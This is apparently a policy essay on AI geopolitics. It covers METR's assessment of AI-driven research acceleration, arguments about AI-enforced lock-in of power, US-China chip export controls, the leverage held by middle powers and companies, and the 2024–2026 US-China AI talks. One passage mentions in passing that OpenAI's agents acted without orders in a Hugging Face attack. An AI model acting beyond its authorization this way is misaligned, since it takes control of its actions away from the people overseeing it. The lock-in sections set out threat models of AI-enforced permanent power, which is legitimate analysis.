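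Outsiders cannot fully check these numbers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, removed the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The stated reason for the removals was that the evidence might help other companies copy Anthropic's techniques. Secrecy that protects a company's lead therefore also makes that lead harder for outsiders to measure.

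METR's judgement is more credible because it has criticized Anthropic before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. These flaws are also a reason to be careful with the fourfold productivity figure, which comes from a staff survey. The economic model and the assessment are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

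Even if METR's numbers are right, they don't show that the acceleration in AI progress is self-sustaining. Rodriguez describes a line of test scores that became about twice as steep around October 2025. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the line keep getting steeper, and one year of data is too little to distinguish that from a one-time increase in pace.

OpenAI is benefiting too. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents could finish alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to the work. METR likewise found that AI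 could not yet make major contributions by itself to the essential stages of training, though Știrile ProTV reports that METR also found no conclusive evidence of big obstacles in the coming year. The British government's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The evidence fits growth at a faster but steady rate better than growth that keeps accelerating, and leaks are substantial, so a country that leads by six months today probably can't count on leading by twelve months later. But if progress stays this fast, each month of its lead will matter more than it did in 2025.

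How much of this would become military power is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in areas where a computer can easily check the result, such as software and mathematics. It is also fairly easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked, so a window of advantage looks more likely in cyber offence than in nuclear deterrence. To defeat a nuclear deterrent, a country might have to track submarines and mobile missiles in the real world, where tests are slow and mistakes could be disastrous.

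### How a temporary lead could become permanent

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could turn a short-lived advantage into a lasting one. He relies partly on *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions technically possible. They treat a feature of society as locked in once a wide range of possible outcomes has shrunk to a few. It can be locked in even if someone has the power to change it, as long as nobody with that power is likely to use it.

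Their main mechanism is an institution that AI enforces. A government would train an AI system to understand and uphold a constitution, give it control over the army and police, and store copies of it in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could restart the original and check whether they still interpreted the constitution as the original did. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

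The goals are relatively easy to store accurately. If three copies of a system each have a 1% chance of error and decide by majority, the chance of a wrong decision is about 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If the original training went wrong, every copy has the same fault, and accurate storage preserves it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident about storage but less sure that developers can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting.

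The political requirement is that someone gives the system enough force to defend itself. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could stay stable for millions of years, but it assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. If two rivals wanted AI to enforce a treaty, each would have to verify that all the military and police AI on both sides obeyed the treaty, including any systems the other side had hidden. But a treaty on AI would not need to last for millions of years to support Amodei's argument, since even a century would be longer than any rule in the six historical cases has lasted so far.

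AI could also free rulers from relying on people to enforce their orders. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces joined a rebellion or let it happen, and machines loyal to the ruler would not do that. Forethought gives the hypothetical example of Stalin using AI copies of himself as every member of the Politburo, the police and the army. Such a regime could survive its founder's death.

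Aging may do little to limit how long dictators rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so having a loyal army would help them more than living longer.

A ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and police with machines would need machines that could do those jobs reliably, resist hacking, and obey in situations nobody had tested. The ruler would also have to survive the transition, when officers would still have weapons and could see that the ruler planned to replace them. They would have a motive and a chance to resist, so the most dangerous period for the ruler might be just before the machines were ready.

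Concentrated power would remove another source of change, foreign pressure. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Forethought expects that if AI sets off an intelligence explosion, one country or alliance will become far more powerful than all others, since even a small lead could become decisive. A world government or a single dominant state would then face no outside competitor.

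A permanent advantage requires growth like that in the table's accelerating row, with leaks too weak to offset it. The leader must also be willing to keep others down, and its rivals must fail to stop it first. A rival that expected to be kept down would have the motive for preventive attack that Fearon describes. If a coalition refused to take complete control, as Amodei does, its rivals could keep developing AI and eventually catch up.

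A leader might not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who secure ten years in power, use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first stage. If that risk halves at each later stage, they have about an 81% chance of keeping power forever. If it stays at 10%, they have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, and they will almost certainly lose power eventually. Past rulers also used their power to gain more, but none reduced the risk fast enough.

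The last mechanism is a claim on space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whichever country was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Forethought estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

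That is very little compared with what the sun produces, but an hour of it equals roughly two billion years of humanity's current energy use. The plan would also need machines that could build an industry from raw materials at their destination, and defence would have to stay easier than attack as technology improved. In earlier periods that favoured defence, such as the age of castles, attackers eventually found new weapons. The other powers would also have to let the first settlers go. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, though a state with no serious rivals might ignore it. This mechanism has the least bearing of the four on the first rules for AI.

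Some supporters admit that the general case for lock-in is incomplete. One blogger, who argues that AI could make this century unusually important, calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later developed the case at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* answers many of the technical doubts but deliberately leaves open how likely people are to build institutions that lock in goals, and it allows that almost nobody would choose to set up one whose goals they could not change later.

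### Lasting rules without a lasting lead

An advantage in capability and the rules that come out of it may not last equally long. A democracy might stay ahead in AI for a century and still rewrite the rules whenever a new government took office. Members of the coalition Amodei wants could also disagree about what to change.

Rules can also become permanent even if no country leads in AI. Two countries with equally good AI might let it enforce a treaty between them. If defence were much easier than attack, even weak states could keep what they had, and the initial division of territory and resources could last. MacAskill thinks some AI-enforced treaties would benefit both sides, because they would avoid the losses of conflict. They would also solve the commitment problem.

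Amodei's argument therefore requires only a temporary lead, provided democracies used it to get a treaty that AI could enforce after their rivals had caught up. AI enforcement would have to bind the democracies too, or their rivals would have no reason to trust it. Such enforcement would also preserve any mistakes in the treaty.

Getting the rival to sign is the harder problem. If Fearon is right that lasting terms make states hold out longer, AI-enforced terms could be the hardest to agree on. If the critical window is only six months, the rival may prefer to wait until it closes. The leader then has leverage only if it can make those six months very damaging for the rival, or if the rival doubts that it will catch up.

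## Who holds leverage over AI today?

The United States has the strongest position in AI, but that position depends heavily on other countries. American companies build the best models and design the best chips. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and in 2026 it turned away most of the advanced chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. American export controls are better at limiting how much AI China can run than at stopping it from building one very capable model.

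### How far ahead is the United States?

ChinaTalk gives the most specific estimate of the American lead in models, six to seven months. Anthropic says the lead might reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States stopped chip smuggling, the renting of American chips abroad, and distillation, but it gives no calculation for that range. ChinaTalk estimates a lead of 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs learned less from American ones. That makes the lower end of Anthropic's range plausible, although Chinese labs also learn from published papers, which export controls would not stop. No comparable estimate supports 24 months.

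Computing power is easier to count. Anthropic expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 4% as much aggregate computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. He multiplied the number of chips each company would make by their performance. The 4% figure assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, twice as many as in his median case, which puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls, and its case for them depends on Huawei being weak, yet it quoted the figures that make Huawei look stronger.

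Epoch AI reached nearly the same result by a different method, estimating how many chips Huawei could get enough memory to make. It expects 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Nvidia's output would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range.

These comparisons cover only two companies. Huawei shipped only about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese suppliers delivered in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Chinese companies also use American chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented.

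Other estimates use different measures. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares only chips made in 2026 and assumes that none reach China from America. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% of the world's AI computing power and all other countries except the United States 10%, which leaves about 75% for the United States. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, without adjusting for the American chips being more powerful. Anthropic also cites a ratio of 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls, but attributes it only to "one study".

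| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Computing power produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling to China | 21–49 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | About 25 to 1 |
| Anthropic, citing an unnamed study | Computing power available under tighter controls | About 11 to 1 |
| Parrack | Computing power for AI | About 9 to 1 |
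| AI Futures Project | Shares of the world's AI computing power | About 5 to 1 |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | About 3 to 1 |

The broader estimates are more useful than Huawei's 4% for assessing bargaining leverage, because China's prospects without a deal depend on all the chips it can use, whoever made them. Five or nine to one is still a large advantage, and AI Futures Project expects the shares to stay about the same through 2027.

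### What each side could withhold

Leverage from a resource lasts only until others can replace it, so the table includes a rough estimate of how long that would take.

| Resource | Main holder | What denial would do | How soon others could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | American companies | Cut users off and give rivals less to copy | Months, for China |
| Chip design | United States | Leave China with fewer and weaker chips | After 2030 |
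| Chip manufacture | Taiwan | Hurt the United States at least as much as China | Many years |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Keep Chinese factories on older processes | Probably after 2030 |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Limit how many AI chips Huawei can finish | Partly by 2028 |
| Energy | China has the most | Little, because neither side buys it from the other | Does not apply |
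| Critical minerals | China | Stop production in many industries | Years |
| Market access | European Union, United States and China | Cost companies sales | No close substitute |
| Open-weight models | Chinese companies | Little, because users already have copies | Does not apply |

Withholding a frontier model can hurt allies more than rivals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Companies in allied countries lost tools they were paying for, while customers in China were less affected because Anthropic already refused to serve them.

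Open-weight (downloadable) models weaken this kind of threat. Brookings points out that such models from China are close to the frontier and cost very little to use. A country that can switch to one loses less if Washington cuts off American models. Beijing gains little power to deny access itself, since it cannot recall files already downloaded. It could stop new releases, though, and Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private.

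The American advantage in chip design is growing. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, and Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions.

Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture its chips. Taiwan could in theory withhold them, but the threat would hardly be believable because Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and on chip exports for income. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does, but it has enough factory space. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000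 in 2027.

SMIC lags in quality mainly because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. SMIC would have bought at least one in 2019 if governments had not blocked the sale, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. Epoch thinks China probably won't have its own until after 2030. The Dutch government does not have full control over ASML's sales, because American rules reach some foreign equipment that relies on American technology. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes a Senate proposal to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

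Memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory should fall from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a more optimistic assessment of China, placing its memory makers one generation behind, while Epoch places them two behind. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a company can learn to make a modern product years before it can make enough of it.

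China's energy supply helps it, but isn't something it can withhold from the United States. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can run inefficient chips in large numbers. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 processors and draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Cheap power improves China's outcome if no agreement is reached, without changing the outcome for the United States.

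Beijing's strongest threat is to cut off critical minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and factory equipment, and it produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce. Washington also suspended a rule that would have extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Other countries have rare earth deposits but would need years to build enough refineries. An embargo would also hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers outside the AI industry, who would press Washington to settle.

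### The chips that Beijing held back

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Nvidia could export to China no more than half of what it shipped to American customers. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States, where they faced a 25% tariff.

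McGuire had warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. But far fewer arrived, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

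Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's explanation in November was a "paucity of orders" from China as it tries to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies do seem to want the H200, however. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On the mainland, a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, around three times the price a year earlier. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia had $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then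 stopped shipping these chips without explaining why.

The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore have roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. By leaving them there, Beijing accepted a large loss to avoid depending on American supplies.

That weakens the threat to withhold chips, which works only on a government that would otherwise accept them. McGuire argued that China was almost certainly bargaining for something better when it refused the H20. Washington then offered something better, and Beijing still kept most of it out. Beijing may be holding out for more advanced chips, but after most of a year, its refusal looks more like settled policy than a bargaining tactic.

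### The November rule

On 16 November 2026 the US government also moved to restrict China's remote access to American chips. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

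Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence.

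TechCrunch calculated that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule would stop a Chinese lab from renting enough in one place, but would not restrict smaller customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

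If Parrack's nine-to-one ratio counts rented chips on China's side, losing a quarter of China's total would raise it to twelve to one. Enforcement may not cut off all of those chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims. Congress has not enacted that bill, so a data centre operator could challenge the rule in court.

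Washington continued to allow some chip sales to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that Trump, on the same day, called selling less advanced chips "a good thing". Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

### Do export controls create leverage or use it up?

Supporters of export controls argue that more chips lead to better models, so denying chips to China preserves the American lead. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that a company with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. Anthropic adds that the effect compounds, because experiments reveal ways to use chips more efficiently. In this view, the lead gives democracies leverage in negotiations.

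RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also supports chip controls but is clearer about their limits. It compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make one excellent product, but not cheaply or in large numbers. Similarly, China could put most of its chips into one model and match American abilities in areas such as cyberattack, while struggling to serve many customers. Chip controls would then give the United States good leverage over trade and the spread of AI, but much less over the dangerous capabilities that the first rules would probably address.

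Critics reply that controls push China to build its own industry. Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese market for AI servers before the controls. Its share fell to about 55% in 2025, while Chinese suppliers reached 41%. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* that chip suppliers in China face pressure to meet up to 80% of demand from domestic sources.

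Anthropic answers that Beijing started subsidizing its chip industry years before the controls. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep protecting Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington does, so that American sales would add to China's total supply. The H200 case supports the prediction about protection, because Beijing protected its own suppliers even when it could have had better chips. It undercuts the prediction about supply, because so few H200s got in. The case also cannot show what Beijing would have done if Washington had never restricted chips, since fear of another cut-off is an obvious reason to refuse American chips now.

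The argument about substitution is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking machines, because chip controls give Chinese buyers a reason to use Huawei, while machine controls limit what Huawei can supply. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips if it had been able to buy extreme ultraviolet machines. A government worried about substitution could therefore allow more chip sales while still restricting the machines, although China would have more computing power in the meantime.

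Others object that export controls are wasted as leverage if Washington will keep them whether or not Beijing signs an agreement, because they then give Beijing no additional reason to sign. The controls still keep China weaker, which may help the United States for other reasons. But Amodei insists on keeping them while proposing coordination with China, which rules out what Beijing would most likely ask for in return.

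Selling chips in return for a commitment is risky because the seller cannot get them back if the buyer breaks the agreement, whereas an operator that rents out chips can cut off a customer within minutes. The November rule could be a better bargaining tool than H200 sales for this reason. It requires licences for large rentals, so Washington can offer access in return for a commitment and withdraw it after a violation. Beijing might reject that offer too, but it has less control over what a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary rents in Malaysia than over the chips that enter China.

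How soon Washington would have to trade depends on how fast its leverage fades. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will still be far behind in 2030, which would give Washington time, though less if Futurum is right about memory. Even a large gap in chips may give Washington less leverage if China cares more about other things. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and robotics than in human-level general AI. Running robots in factories takes far less computing power than racing to build the most capable model.

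### Europe's market and its limits

The European Union's leverage comes mostly from its market of about 450 million consumers. Under its AI Act, a company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited uses of AI, the maximum is 7% or €35 million. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or take it off the market.

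A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. That is a serious cost but probably not enough to make it leave Europe. Following one set of rules everywhere is often cheaper than building a separate European product, so EU law can affect models used elsewhere. Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

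The threat to exclude a model is weaker, because Europe would also lose access to it and has few good alternatives. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may together spend more than $700 billion in 2026. A company could also delay its best products in Europe, as Apple and Meta did in 2024, and let European customers complain to their own governments.

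The AI Act also does not apply to systems that governments use only for military purposes or national security. Europe can do a lot to shape rules for AI products, but its market gives it little influence over how the American or Chinese armed forces use AI.

### What middle powers can bargain with

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each supply something that American AI companies cannot easily replace. Japan's role is less well known than the others', but its companies make many of the wafers, chemicals and production tools that chip factories use. Brookings points out that these countries depend just as much on American processors, models and cloud services. Japan's Noetra project, for example, is developing AI for robots and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

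Controlling a chokepoint can protect a middle power without letting it dictate terms. South Korea could do quick and large damage by refusing to sell memory chips to Nvidia, but it would lose its best customer and perhaps some American military protection. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their positions as threats, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Their leverage is more believable when used defensively, to give Washington a reason not to cut them off.

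A country without a chokepoint can still get better terms if it has something Washington wants. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates, which has cheap energy and a lot of money to invest in AI, into a group of countries with easier access to American technology, alongside allies such as Britain and Japan. Malaysia and Singapore host many data centres, but four months later Washington imposed new licence requirements on them because it saw them as routes to China.

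Some countries can bargain by keeping good relations with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and a rival organization that China launched in July 2026. Washington may try to stop countries from joining both. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter that describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter does not name China, so it could also apply to a project that middle powers set up among themselves.

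### The companies that own the models

Private companies own most of what governments are bargaining over. These companies have leverage because of what they know and because governments cannot replace them. A government can stop Nvidia from exporting a chip, but it has no power to make anyone design a better one. A government that wants to limit a new model also has to rely on the developer for much of its information about what the model can do.

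Nvidia has tested this influence more than any other company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the government allowed H200 sales, arguing that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the American government suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The new rule followed within days. According to WilmerHale, the bureau said the rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump acknowledged that the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, had disagreed over how to handle Megaspeed.

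Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors cannot get them. Each says its preferred policy serves national security. Their disagreement lets officials choose between experts and makes it harder for the industry to dictate export policy. Companies would have more influence on a question where their interests aligned, such as how much access inspectors get to their research.

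## Are the rules already being written, and by whom?

Governments have begun to write rules for AI, but they have done little to regulate how rival powers may build and use advanced systems, which is the subject of Amodei's argument. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. American officials say the two countries have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though neither government has put that in writing. The European Union has gone further, with binding rules for the most capable models, but companies there build few of them.

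### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold such talks. The American side raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for making rules. The two governments published no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

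The United States wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without negotiating over its chip controls, while China treated the controls as part of the subject. The two governments have not settled that disagreement.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China was accepting a rule that Western nuclear powers had written first. This gives mild support to the idea that early wording spreads. But neither side had to give up much, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision, and there was no way to check that either was complying.

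### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and gave AI little attention. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account explicitly mentioned technology competition. The leaders set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", which CFR, an American think tank, thought left chips and AI "outside the room". Trump said afterwards that AI guardrails and the H200 chip had been on the agenda, but The Next Web saw this as a signal about procedure more than a policy. Chinese scholars were more hopeful, with Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) saying the meeting helped put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing.

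The September summit in Washington produced more. A week earlier, American and Chinese security experts whose discussions feed into the official talks had described the danger they wanted governments to prepare for. In their example, reported in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and the affected country has only minutes to decide whether the other government attacked it.

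US and Chinese officials held talks on AI that month. Roytburg (2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, though they had already held AI talks in Geneva, and notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On the eve of his talks with Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

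Two days later both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what information each side would have to give.

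A government could use the channel to explain that one of its systems had acted without orders, much as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message, so in a crisis the other side would have little reason to believe it without evidence, perhaps records of what the system did.

By November Bessent wanted the dialogue to do more. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On the same day, 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious, saying officials had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

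### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Frudd (*Bessent*, 2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways during that interview. In one, humans would always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" would begin without human involvement.

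The first version is much stricter. If a general ordered an offensive and drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first version, but the general's order might satisfy the second. The second version also fits better with American plans. In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

Neither version defines human involvement. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's armed forces want AI because it would let them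 decide faster than an opponent.

The Chinese account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view of what should happen, and does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. It also uses the term "artificial intelligence", despite what the White House said in September about the name.

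VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the meeting. China may well agree with the principle, since it accepted human control over nuclear weapons in 2024. But the Shenzhen understanding is weaker in form than the Lima one, because in Lima both governments published the same commitment. If the United States later accused China of breaking the Shenzhen agreement, China could deny having made it.

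The three-way meeting with President Vladimir Putin of Russia on the same day did produce a written declaration. STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026) lists its four subjects as reform of the United Nations, energy, the reach of international courts, and nuclear security, so the declaration did not cover AI.

Some reports also say that Trump and Xi agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump added that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The exact wording is doubtful because BigGo Finance's version of Trump's APEC speech differs a good deal from VOA's, so its quotations may have been through translation.

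On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details and no date for negotiating them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump has said several times that he and Xi want some limits on AI, but there is no evidence that they have chosen any.

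### Did the outcome follow leverage?

By late November, Washington did not appear to have gained more than Beijing, though it should have if better AI brought better terms.

| | What it wanted | What it had by late November |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods | Agreement on the channel, and no announced exchange |
| | More Chinese purchases of farm goods | Soybean purchases on schedule, but only a fraction of the other purchases |
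| | More rare earths | Shipments far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 |
| | The release of two detained Americans | Neither released |
| China | Fewer restrictions on chips | Licensed H200 sales, but new limits on renting chips abroad |
| | American restraint over Taiwan | Trump's statement that he does not support Taiwanese independence |
| | A stable trade relationship | A truce that lasts until 10 January 2027 |

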